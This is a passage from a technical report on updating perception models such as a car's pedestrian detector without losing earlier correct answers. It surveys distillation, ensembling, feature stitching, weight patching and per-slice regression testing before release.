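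Training once on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss. Fully fine-tuned PlanTF scored 0.480 with joint training, compared with 0.258 when it learned the groups one by one. But none of the jointly trained models beat the closed-loop score of its deployed version, so forgetting between updates cannot explain all of the loss. Joint training also left out the original data, except for some overlap in PlanTF's case.

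### Evidence from detectors

Studies of repeatedly updated detectors find large losses too, but usually report average precision for each dataset. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a detector first on BDD100K, then on Cityscapes street scenes, and then on a rainy version of Cityscapes. After plain fine-tuning, average precision over the three was 43.6. An older method that stored 200 images per dataset reached 51.5. Their own method, which stores no images, reached 58.2. It adds a small set of parameters for each dataset and avoids changes in directions that earlier datasets use.

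The new method had a higher average than a competing method, which averaged only 49.4. But on BDD100K, the oldest dataset, the new method scored 50.7 and the competing method scored 51.6. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores each image collection separately and then averages the scores, because the largest test set would dominate a pooled score.

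*Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026) shows that a score on new data can be misleading. One method that tries to protect important parameters without storing data reached 46.7% on the newest kind of image but fell below 22% on the previous one. Training on everything together gave 42.6% overall, but the first method would look better if judged only on the new images.

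A system that automatically updates a car's detector could run into this problem. In *AdaptAV*, Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026) used a large cloud model to label footage from the vehicle, then retrained the small onboard detector on those labels. Average precision for cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60% on the new footage, but this does not show whether the detector still worked on the scenes it had learned first. The labels are also a risk for pedestrian detection, because the large model's average precision for people was only 45%.

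Monga and colleagues come closer to studying slices by combining weather with object classes. They taught detectors to find cars and trucks on clear nights, then people and buses on clear days, then riders, bikes and motorcycles in fog. Their method scored 88.57% on an index of how well a detector retains earlier abilities. However, the detector first learned to find people in daylight, so the index does not measure whether an update for fog makes it worse at finding people at night.

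Some losses affect objects outside the labelled test set. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, fine-tuned broadly trained detectors on narrow sets of classes and then tested them on 21,861 objects from other classes. One detector, OWLv2, covered 98% of these objects with at least one of its top candidate boxes before fine-tuning and 78% afterwards. Its average precision on them fell from 55.6 to 7.2, mostly because it no longer named them correctly. Accuracy on the new classes improved.

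Bui and colleagues also found that accuracy on the new classes did not indicate which model was safer. Two training methods with identical accuracy differed by 11.4 points in their coverage of the other objects. Among five models trained with the same method but different seeds, the most accurate covered the fewest of these objects. The pedestrian detector's classes do not change, so it may lose less coverage. A team that also relies on it to notice unlabelled obstacles would need to test separately how many it still finds, which takes one extra pass over labelled images.

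## Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

Replay protects old abilities by keeping old images in the training data. A team can also penalise the candidate during training for answering differently from the deployed version. This is a form of distillation, in which one network (the teacher) supplies target outputs for another (the student). Distillation usually makes a small network imitate a large one. In an update, the teacher is the older and often weaker model, and the team wants the student to copy only the teacher's correct answers.

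### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues proposed the method that most later work builds on, focal distillation. It needs labelled training images and a frozen copy of the old model. For each image, both networks compute a raw score for every class, known as a logit. The training loss is

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum over images of (α + β × c) × D

D is half the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' logits. c is 1 if the old model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. Every image gets the weight α, and images the old model got right get the extra weight β. λ scales the whole penalty.

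If the old model scores an image 2.0 for "person" and 0.5 for "background", and the new one scores it 1.0 and 1.5, D is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. With α = 1 and β = 5, the image adds 6 to the sum if the old model was right and 1 if it was wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested the method by training the same small network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. The old model's error rate was 30.24%. The last column shows the share of images that went from wrong to right, which can be calculated from the error rates and the NFR.

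| α | β | Error, new model | NFR | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no treatment) | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| 1 | 0 (plain distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% | 2.40% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

Compared with no treatment, focal distillation with β = 5 cut the NFR by nearly two thirds and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. Plain distillation reduced the NFR less and lost more accuracy. Copying the old model only where it was right (α = 0) was worse still on both counts. Yan and colleagues think the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can avoid negative flips. Giving more weight to images that the old model got right, without copying its logits, cut the NFR only to 5.72%.

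The benefit of focal distillation depends on the kind of update. When the new model had twice as many classes to learn as the old one, it reduced the negative flip rate only from 8.05% to about 7%. Starting from the old model's parameters instead of random ones did not prevent negative flips either.

A deep network is right on nearly all the images it trained on, so c is nearly always 1 for those images and the method becomes plain distillation with a larger weight. The filter matters most on images the old model never trained on, such as the added wet-road scenes.

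### How copying holds back a repair

Distillation pulls the new model towards the old one on every slice, including the one the team wants to repair. The deployed pedestrian detector misses 30% of people at night on wet roads. A candidate that learns to reproduce the detector's scores on such images also learns to miss some of those people.

The one-parameter example used earlier shows the trade-off. Suppose the deployed version has *t* = 0, with a loss of 1 on both slices, and the team retrains with weight 0.7 on slice A. Without distillation, *t* moves to 0.4. With distillation, represented here by a penalty of *t*² for moving away from the old value, *t* moves only to 0.2.

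| | Loss on A (repaired) | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained, no distillation | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| Retrained, with distillation | 0.64 | 1.44 |

Distillation cuts the harm to B by more than half, but it removes almost half of the improvement on A. Applying the penalty only to images from B would still hold *t* back, because both slices share it. Such a filter helps only as far as the network can treat images from the two slices differently.

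Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they doubled the number of training images per class. Focal distillation lowered the NFR from 3.98% to 2.85%, but the share of images that went from wrong to right also fell, from about 8.9% to 6.5%. The new model's error rate was therefore about a percentage point higher than without focal distillation. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which images lost their corrections, and the study does not break them down. If they were mostly images the update was meant to fix, like the wet-road scenes, the update would have failed.

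### Averaging several networks

Ensembling also reduces negative flips, without training the new model to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues trained two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks, each network with a different seed, and averaged the logits within each ensemble. The negative flip rate (NFR) between the two ensembles was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% between two single networks. The error rate also fell, to about 26%.

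*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains why averaging helps by treating an image's logits as random numbers that vary with the seed. Averaging *m* networks divides the variance by *m*, so the result changes less from one training run to the next. The differences between the logits of 256 trained copies of ResNet-18 closely matched this theory.

Suppose that, for one image, the logit of the right class exceeds the best wrong one by 1 on average, and that this difference is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 1. A single network is then right 84% of the time. The chance of a negative flip, where one network is right and a second one is wrong, is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13%. Averaging the logits of eight networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, so the ensemble is right 99.8% of the time and the chance of a negative flip between two such ensembles is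 about 0.2%.

If the average difference were −1 instead, a single network would still be right 16% of the time, but the ensemble almost never would. Averaging makes wrong answers more consistent, just as it does right ones, so it does not fix a slice that most of the networks get wrong.

Averaging also removes only the flips that come from chance. When the two ensembles have different designs, their average logits differ, and the NFR levels off above zero no matter how many networks they contain. New training data should have the same effect. In the worked example, averaging might prevent many of the 16 or so new misses of wheelchair users that plain retraining causes, but leave most of the candidate's other 20 new misses.

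The drawback is the extra computation. An ensemble of 16 networks has 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, and a car would have to run all 16 on every camera frame.

#### Compressing the ensemble into one network

ELODI (Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition) keeps most of the benefit at the running cost of one network. It works as follows:

1. The team trains eight networks of the new design on the new data, each with a different seed.
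2. It averages their logits for each training image.
3. It trains one more network of the same design, with the ordinary loss plus a penalty for departing from the average. The penalty covers only the ten highest-scoring classes, because the class that a flipped image wrongly receives usually had a high score already.
4. It releases this last network and discards the other eight.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues tested an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column again follows from the others.

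| Method | Error, old model | Error, new model | NFR | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% | 9.9% |
| Plain distillation | 30.24% | 28.38% | 3.20% | 5.1% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.8% |
| ELODI | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% | 10.0% |
| Ensembles of eight | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% | 5.9% |

ELODI halved the negative flip rate (NFR) without reducing corrections, because the student never learns from the old model. The ensembles made fewer corrections because the old ensemble was already right on more images.

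The old model in the ELODI row was also trained with ELODI, and a team with an ordinary deployed version does not have such a model. For that case, Zhao, Shen and colleagues add a second penalty for departing from the old model, which brings back some copying of it. Ricci and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a teacher made of eight new models and the old one. With that teacher, the NFR fell from 9.15% to 7.61% for an ImageNet classifier extended from 500 to 1,000 classes.

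ELODI becomes more attractive over a series of releases. In a chain of three ImageNet models, each larger than the last, the NFR with ELODI was about 2.2% at both updates, compared with 3.9% and 4.4% without it. Each release requires nine training runs.

### Adding a second teacher

Ricci and colleagues keep the old model as a teacher but add another to offset its errors. They first train a reference model on all the data in the ordinary way, then train the final model with

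loss = adjusted ordinary loss + λ × focal distillation from the old model + λ × focal distillation from the reference model

One method for updates that add classes gives each teacher extra weight on the images it gets right. During training, its adjusted loss also adds a constant to the scores of the new classes, which makes them easier to predict. To compensate, the model has to learn a wider gap between right and wrong answers for the old classes. That gap remains when the constant is removed after training.

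They tested it on the update mentioned at the start of this report, in which a larger network learned 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 500. All the NFRs are for the original 500 classes.

| Method | Error, original classes | Error, all classes | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 22.32% | 26.38% | 6.14% |
| Focal distillation | 21.78% | 26.03% | 5.21% |
| ELODI, with the old model as an extra teacher | 20.42% | 24.36% | 4.27% |
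| Two teachers and adjusted loss | 19.23% | 24.95% | 3.79% |

The new method had the lowest NFR, but ELODI had lower error over all classes. The second teacher's contribution is also unclear. Ricci and colleagues tried removing the constant while keeping distillation, but they report the same figures for this as for focal distillation from the old model alone. A pedestrian detector that gains no new classes could use only the second teacher, so a team would need to test that teacher's effect.

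### Keeping resistance to manipulated images

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* applies the two-teacher idea to robustness negative flips. An attack is a small change to an image meant to make a model fail, and a robustness negative flip occurs when an attack fails on the old model but a fresh attack succeeds on the new one.

The method, RCAT, starts from an already trained model that is better than the old one overall, and fine-tunes it on attacked images. The loss for each image is

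loss = γ × ordinary loss + α × D(starting model) + β × c × D(old model)

The three weights add up to 1, and c is 1 if the old model resists the attack. The student therefore copies the better model on every image, and the old model only on images that the old model got right. This avoids the problem Yan and colleagues had with α = 0, since the student still has a teacher for every image.

The experiment used seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist attacks. Of the updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, the researchers kept the ten with the most robustness flips and evaluated them on 2,000 test images. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with simply swapping in the better model.

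| Method | Error, ordinary images | NFR, ordinary images | Error, attacked images | NFR, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Standard focal distillation improved both figures on ordinary images but made the model much worse on attacked ones. In the worst case, the robustness flip rate rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. RCAT avoided this damage but reduced robustness flips by only 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000. In three of the ten updates, they increased slightly.

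Focal distillation here trained only on ordinary images, so its training did not preserve the old model's answers on attacked images. A detector could have the same problem. If the distillation images include very few wheelchair users, the penalty for new mistakes will mostly preserve correct detections of people on foot.

### Choosing images that reduce flips

In active learning, a model helps choose which unlabelled images people should label next. Each round adds labelled images and trains a new model, so it is an update. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) found that accuracy rose from round to round on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, while the NFR fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on CIFAR-100.

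The negative flip rate (NFR) rose with each round when some classes were rare, but fell when all classes were equally common. The experiment with rare classes used 15 classes from CIFAR-100, with seven cut from 500 training images to 100 and the other eight made rare in the test set. Because the test set consisted mostly of the classes with little training data, the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from each group.

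Their method, RoSE, narrows the choice of images to likely negative flips:

1. It runs the previous and current models on the unlabelled images and keeps those whose predicted class has changed.
2. It ranks these by how likely the current model is to be wrong, and uses accuracy on a small labelled set to decide how many to keep.
3. An existing selection rule then picks images to label from this group.

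The first step also lets through images that both models got wrong in different ways, but labelling those may be useful too. On CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers tested RoSE with seven selection rules. After about 20,600 labels, RoSE reduced the NFR by 0.1 to 1.2 points. In the case with the largest reduction, the NFR fell from 10.1% to 8.9% and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6%. With one rule on a 200-class dataset, however, RoSE lowered the NFR in only about a fifth of the rounds, though accuracy improved in about nine tenths of them.

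The pedestrian team could do something similar by running both versions on unlabelled footage and labelling the scenes where they disagree. Unlike distillation, this adds correct labels, so it does not teach the candidate the deployed version's mistakes. This method can't find people whom both versions miss.

### Whether fewer flips means fewer in every slice

None of these studies reports the NFR for each slice. Ricci and colleagues separate the original classes from the rest, and the robustness study separates ordinary images from attacked ones. The robustness study is the closest to a test by slice, and its result is discouraging: the method that most reduced flips on one kind of image greatly increased them on the other. All the studies use classifiers, so the effect on the people a detector misses is untested.

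Negative flips could easily fall overall without falling for the people most at risk. Suppose distillation removed two thirds of the candidate's negative flips in every slice except wheelchair users. The total would fall from 228 to 100 and the overall NFR from 2.28% to 1.0%, but the candidate would still miss 36 wheelchair users that the old model detected. A team could compare losses by group, as the group-referenced objective does, or weaken the distillation penalty on the repaired slice and strengthen it elsewhere. The second option needs few extra labels because the team already knows which training images show wet roads at night.

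*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes methods that keep the old model in service and, for each input, either choose between the two models' predictions or combine them. In the worked example, a system that accepted a detection from either version would find 356 of the 400 wheelchair users (89%) and 522 of the 600 people on wet roads at night (87%), which meets the requirements. But the car would have to run two detectors and would inherit the false alarms of both. Raising the thresholds to remove these false alarms would lower recall again.

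### Other software that reads the network's features

A retrained network can keep all its correct detections and still break software that uses its internal features, the numbers it computes before producing its detections. In some self-driving systems, the policy, which chooses steering and speed, takes these features as input. Two networks can detect the same pedestrians but represent them with different numbers, so a policy trained on one network's features may fail on the other's.

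Image search has the same problem, because a company that replaces its model may not want to recompute the features of every stored image. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) defines an update as compatible if the new model's queries search the old collection better than the old model's queries did. It also counts the queries that worked before the update but fail after it, since an average can hide them here too.

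Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested ways of updating the perception network of a simulated car. They compared leaving the policy as it was, retraining it from scratch and fine-tuning all of it. They also tried stitching, which leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small layer to convert the new features into the form it expects:

- The linear version finds the matrix that best converts new features into old ones, using 2,048 pairs of features from the same scenes.
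- The convolutional version applies the same small set of weights at every position in the feature map. It learns them in one pass over labelled simulator images, while the networks on either side stay fixed.

The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The score was 98.6 with the original perception network.

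| Change to the perception network | No action | Retrained policy | Fine-tuned policy | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensors | 15.3 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Trained on real streets | 34.8 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The first row matters most for routine updates. Retraining the perception network with the same data and design but a new seed cut the driving score by almost two thirds. A simple linear conversion restored nearly all of the lost score. A team that checked only the perception network's own accuracy would have missed this failure.

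Stitching also took much less time than retraining. For the change of sensors, retraining the policy took 22.2 hours and 70,000 steps of simulated driving. Convolutional stitching took 0.9 hours and linear stitching about a minute, and neither needed new driving. The abstract gives the 22.2 and 0.9 hours for the network trained on real streets, but the paper's comparison of training times is for the change of sensors.

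The last row is a less fair comparison because the convolutional layer learned from labelled simulator images, while the retrained policy had to use features from a network trained only on real street images. Retraining that network on simulator images might have closed much of the gap.

All the driving scores come from one scenario, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, so they don't measure how the car behaves around pedestrians. Stitching can also lose some of the new network's accuracy. After the change of sensors, the overlap between the predicted and true maps of the scene, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.60 with the network's own output layers and 0.54 through the convolutional layer.

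Linear stitching also brings back the problem of copied errors. It is fitted to reproduce the old network's features in every scene, including those where the old network missed a pedestrian. If the fitting data include many such scenes, the converted features may leave out some pedestrians that the new network can now detect, and the policy would not receive that information. A team could exclude those scenes from the fit, then test whether the car brakes for pedestrians on wet roads at night, which the retraining was meant to improve.

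## Patching a model instead of retraining it

As with stitching, some teams try to fix a weak slice by changing as little of the perception model as they can. Researchers call this model patching, after the small fixes programmers apply to finished software, but they use the term for two different methods. In one, the team still trains the classifier, using altered images that teach it to ignore the differences between groups. In the other, the team changes the finished model's parameters (weights) without going back to the original training data.

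### Teaching a classifier to ignore group differences

Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, introduced the first meaning with a method called CAMEL, which needs a group label for every training image. For birds photographed on land or water, it works as follows:

1. For each class, the team trains a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate images between two sets without matched examples. One turns landbirds on land into landbirds on water, and the other does the reverse.
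2. These networks produce a version of every training image for each group in its class.
3. The team trains the classifier on a group-robust loss plus λ times a consistency loss. The group-robust part takes the worst-off group within each class and averages over the classes.

The consistency loss penalises the classifier for answering differently when only the background has changed:

consistency loss = ½ × (S + T)

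S is the average divergence between the predictions for the translated versions and the mean of those predictions. T is the divergence between the prediction for the original image and the same mean. Divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal. If the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 on the original and the land version but 0.5 on the water version, the mean is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.11. The loss would be zero if the classifier gave the same probabilities every time, even if they were wrong, so the method still needs the ordinary labels.

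Goel and colleagues prove that the CycleGAN and consistency losses together limit how much a prediction can differ between two images that are alike except for their group. This limit does not guarantee any group's accuracy. The table compares CAMEL with ordinary training, with results averaged over three runs.

| Group | Ordinary training | CAMEL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.9% | 90.8% | −8.1 |
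| Landbirds on water | 75.1% | 90.4% | +15.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.7% | 89.7% | +17.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.0% | 89.6% | −5.4 |
| Women, not blonde | 81.1% | 92.2% | +11.1 |
| Men, not blonde | 98.1% | 93.7% | −4.4 |
| Women, blonde | 98.1% | 91.1% | −7.0 |
| Men, blonde | 60.0% | 83.5% | +23.5 |

Average accuracy rose from 86.3% to 90.9% on the birds and from 88.3% to 92.9% on the portraits, yet four of the eight groups got worse. They are the groups that the shortcut had helped. If the ordinary classifier had been in service, CAMEL would have caused four slice regressions. (The 90.9% is slightly higher than the accuracy of any of the four bird groups, which is impossible for their average, so one of the published figures must be a little off. The error is far too small to explain an eight-point loss.)

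The image translation may also matter less than the rest of the method. When the team replaced it with ordinary alterations such as rotations and colour shifts, the highest worst-group accuracy on the bird images was 88.5%, against 89.1% with translation. These alterations needed a weaker consistency penalty because they sometimes distort the features that identify the bird.

Goel and colleagues also tested CAMEL on photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a coloured bandage beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so a classifier could treat a bandage as a sign of a benign lesion. CAMEL raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 65.6% to 78.9%, but the chance that a malignant image scored higher than a benign one stayed at 92.5%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from calling more lesions malignant, including some benign ones. CAMEL's worst-group accuracy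 was 77.5%, below its accuracy on malignant lesions, which suggests that a benign group was the worst in at least one run.

#### Matching real images

*RealPatch* (Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, 2022) pairs real photographs instead of generating images. The method uses features from a pretrained network to estimate how likely each photograph is to belong to each group. It discards photographs whose group is nearly certain, then pairs each remaining one with a similar photograph from the other group. The consistency loss applies to these pairs. In the portraits, the pairs usually shared pose, expression and accessories but not always hair colour, which the classifier had to predict. If a pair had different labels, the loss would push the classifier towards giving both photographs the same answer.

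On Waterbirds, RealPatch reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training. The group-robust loss alone reached 83.1%, so matching added only 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Goel and colleagues reported a stable 89.1% for CAMEL, but when Romiti and colleagues ran it three times, its worst-group accuracy averaged 76.8% with a standard deviation of 18 points, so at least one run must have performed very poorly.

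RealPatch also works where there are too few images to train a CycleGAN. On about 2,000 wildlife photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7%, an increase that was again smaller than the variation between runs. It handles only attributes with two values, such as a wet or dry road.

### Mixing old and new weights

The second meaning comes from Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. They worked with CLIP, which can take on new classes without retraining because it matches images to phrases. Their method, PAINT, has two steps:

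1. Fine-tune the model on the task it does badly. The team keeps the part that reads text fixed, so the model can still handle any class that someone can describe.
2. Mix each old weight with the corresponding fine-tuned one:

patched weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × fine-tuned weights

At α = 0 this is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The team measures accuracy at many values of α on held-out images from both the weak task and a task it wants to preserve, then picks the α with the highest average accuracy across the two tasks.

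On nine tasks, including reading traffic signs and classifying satellite images, PAINT raised the accuracy of a large CLIP model by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. In a demonstration by Ilharco and colleagues, a smaller model learning handwritten digits reached a good compromise at α of about 0.25. Its digit accuracy rose from 48% in the old model to 96% at α = 0.25 and nearly 100% after full fine-tuning. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 90% up to α = 0.25 but fell to 43% after full fine-tuning.

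The pedestrian team could try this if it had produced the candidate by fine-tuning the deployed version. If recall changed linearly with α, wet-road recall would reach the required 80% at α = 0.67, but recall for wheelchair users would already have dropped below 82% at α = 0.6, so no mixture would pass. If most of the gains came at low α and most of the losses at high α, as with CLIP on digits, an α of about 0.3 might satisfy both requirements. Trying many values takes little compute because each needs only a test run. Ilharco and colleagues found that early stopping and lower learning rates offered much the same trade-offs, but each setting required another round of fine-tuning.

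Mixing works less well for small models and for ResNets, an older convolutional design. Damage also builds up with repeated patching. After nine tasks in sequence, plain fine-tuning left the smaller CLIP model 4.6 points worse than the original, averaged over old and new tasks. Mixing after each task left it about 11 points better, but the model fell further behind a set of specialised models with each added task.

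#### Why separately trained networks do not mix

Mixing relies on the two networks storing the same things in the same places. For example, a tiny network trained to output *x* − *y* might store *x* in its first hidden unit and *y* in its second, then subtract the second from the first. Another network, trained from a different random start, may store *y* in the first unit and *x* in the second, then subtract the first from the second. Both networks give the correct output.

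Averaging the two networks' weights makes both hidden units compute (*x* + *y*) ÷ 2. The output weights are +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, so they average to zero, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

Fine-tuning starts from the old network and usually changes its weights only a little, so each unit tends to keep its role. Ilharco and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, mixing the weights of two networks gave accurate results when the networks shared part of their training. This doesn't guarantee that a new mixture will be accurate, so the team must test the one it intends to release.

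#### What an unchanged average can hide

PAINT preserves average accuracy on the tasks the team measures, but accuracy on a slice can still fall, as the earlier one-parameter example illustrates. The average of the two slice losses is 1 + t². Training minimized this average at the deployed version's *t* = 0, but did not minimize the loss on either slice. If a patch moves *t* to 0.1, the average loss rises by only 1%, while the loss on B rises by 21%, from 1 to 1.21. The average barely changes because the loss on A falls by almost as much.

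In the published results for the large CLIP model patched on traffic signs, an α of about 0.6 gives the best average of sign and ImageNet accuracy on the test images. This raises accuracy on signs from about 51% to 99% and lowers ImageNet accuracy by about half a point, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, drops from about 78% to 70%. Choosing α using CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet would have given about 0.4, with 97% on signs and 76% on CIFAR-100. Ilharco and colleagues report that the best α hardly depends on the preserved task, but they averaged that result over all nine patches.

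Patching a model for one dataset can lower its accuracy on a closely related one. Seven of eight tests on related datasets showed gains of 1.1 to 19.2 points, but a patch for one set of satellite images lowered accuracy on another set from 71.0% to 69.7%.

### Editing one rule

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed a single layer, using one altered image. To make an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They then changed the layer so that its input for the snowy road produced the output it had originally given for the normal road.

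For a simple linear layer with weights W, the smallest such change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Here *k* is the layer's input for the snowy road and *v* its output for the ordinary road. The new layer turns *k* into exactly *v*. The output for any other input *u* shifts by the change in the output for *k*, multiplied by (kᵀu) ÷ (kᵀk), which measures how much *u* overlaps with *k*. With no overlap the output stays the same, and with an overlap of 0.2 it shifts by a fifth as much as the output for *k*. Santurkar and colleagues used a more elaborate version that also accounts for the layer's other inputs, but the effect on other images still depends on how the network represents them.

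The edit reduced errors on snowy photographs of several kinds of vehicle, not just police vans. Fine-tuning on the same image did not help. In a larger test with artificially altered images, edits often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

To look for side effects, the team tested 246 ImageNet images that contained snow, such as pictures of skis. Accuracy dropped from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images, so more than three may have been newly misclassified. This is a good check because it covers the slice most likely to suffer. The larger test was less specific: the team rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that limit would allow 125 more errors, enough to misclassify every image in two classes and half the images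 in a third.

Santurkar and colleagues also warn that some edits are wrong in principle. For example, a model should not be edited to treat snow as road if snow is the only way to recognise one of its classes. In a pedestrian detector, an edit that made wet roads look dry might remove the reflections that help it find people.

### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler way to confine a change is to freeze every layer except the last and refit that layer on balanced data. The network's internal features then stay the same for every input, so a driving policy that uses them would not need the stitching described earlier. The detector's own outputs can still change for any input, because every score passes through the refitted layer.

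The method can only reweight features that already exist. If the network represents a wheelchair user and a bicycle in nearly the same way, no final layer can separate them. The method can also strengthen one shortcut when used against another, as it did slightly with the background shortcut when Li and colleagues used it against the object shortcut on UrbanCars. A team therefore has to test every slice, as it would after full retraining.

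### Repairs with guarantees

Some methods guarantee their result mathematically. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changes one layer so that the network gives the required answer on every input in a chosen repair set. The set can consist of individual images or of regions of inputs with flat boundaries, such as all the blends between a clear photograph and a foggy copy of it.

If the pedestrian team could apply this to a detector and put 600 wet-road pedestrians in the repair set, the new version would find all 600. The guarantee would not extend to other wet-road pedestrians, because nobody can write "pedestrians at night on a wet road" as a set of limits on pixel values. The paper measures side effects separately as drawdown, the accuracy the network loses on a set of inputs unlike the repaired ones. Drawdown is an average, so it can hide a regression on one slice, and it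 excludes inputs that resemble the repaired ones.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) criticises methods that alter weights directly, because changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. It presents a repair method for networks that divide the input space into regions and follow a single linear formula within each. The method leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction confined to the region containing the faulty input.

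Patching makes side effects much easier to limit, but a patch that affects few other images also fixes few other images. Fixing a weak slice requires a change that generalizes to new scenes, and any such change can also alter answers that were already right.

### Edits to vision-language models

Researchers who edit vision-language models, which answer questions about images, face the same conflict. *DualEdit* (2025) defines three measures of an edit. Reliability is accuracy on the edited cases, generality is accuracy on reworded questions and equivalent images, and locality is how often the model gives the same answer as before on unrelated inputs. Locality has the same flaw as churn, in that correcting a mistake on an unrelated input makes the score worse. It also covers only the unrelated inputs chosen for the test.

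*BalancEdit* (2025) treats generality and locality as a trade-off and adjusts how far each edit reaches. *ReasonEdit* (2026) tested BalancEdit and other editors on a long series of edits, checking a random 50 of the accumulated edits after every 200. Methods that changed weights, including BalancEdit, got steadily worse at both the edited cases and their variations, and BalancEdit's locality also fell. GRACE, which retrieves stored edits when needed, had the best locality. A detector given a small patch with every release could deteriorate in the same way, even if each patch passed its own test.

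A newer test looks for harm close to the edit. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses an image generator to alter the picture used for the edit so that it clearly shows each possible answer in turn, then measures whether the edited model's answer changes to match. A model that had only memorised a new answer for that picture would fail. The pedestrian team could do the same by erasing the person from a wet-road scene that the edit fixed and checking that the detector no longer reports anyone there.

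## Regression tests for each slice and the decision to release

Retraining, distillation and patching can all make a model perform worse on a slice, so a team has to test every candidate version before release. A regression suite is a fixed, versioned set of tests that every candidate must pass. A release gate is the rule for deciding from the results whether to release the candidate.

Regression tests are rare in open-source machine learning. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) found them in only three of nine systems, where they made up 1.43% of the test cases on average. One of the three, nupic, runs a benchmark at every change and compares the accuracy with fixed thresholds.

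Companies that build self-driving systems test far more, but they use different criteria for deciding when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine such companies in six countries, who planned their tests around the function, its requirements and the available data. A person often makes the final decision to release. *GateLens* (2025) describes release managers in the car industry who weigh test results, effects on other vehicle systems and safety rules.

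### What goes into the suite

A suite for the pedestrian detector would have four parts:

- **Slices from requirements.** If a requirement mentions wheelchair users or wet roads at night, the suite needs enough of those pedestrians to measure recall on them.
- **Weaknesses fixed before.** Every repair leaves behind test images of the scenes that prompted it, which reveal whether a later release has undone the fix.
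- **Past incidents.** These include collisions, near misses and late braking, with the frames leading up to each one.
- **A random sample of recent driving.** It can reveal slices that nobody has described yet.

According to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that summarised a 2021 company talk, Tesla ran new detectors in cars without letting them drive, turned their wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained. It went through this loop seven times for one release. If the failing images themselves went into training, the next model could pass the tests by memorising them. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), one person's notes on the company's practice, adds that Tesla labelled a first set of test images for a new detector before training it.

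Tests for old fixes matter most when a fix started as a temporary measure. *AWML* (2025), an open-source framework for driving perception, lets a team make a "band-aid" model when one project has a problem. The next product model starts from a general base model, so it does not inherit the band-aid model's changes. The fix carries over only if the team adds suitable images to the product's training data, and a regression test would show if they forgot.

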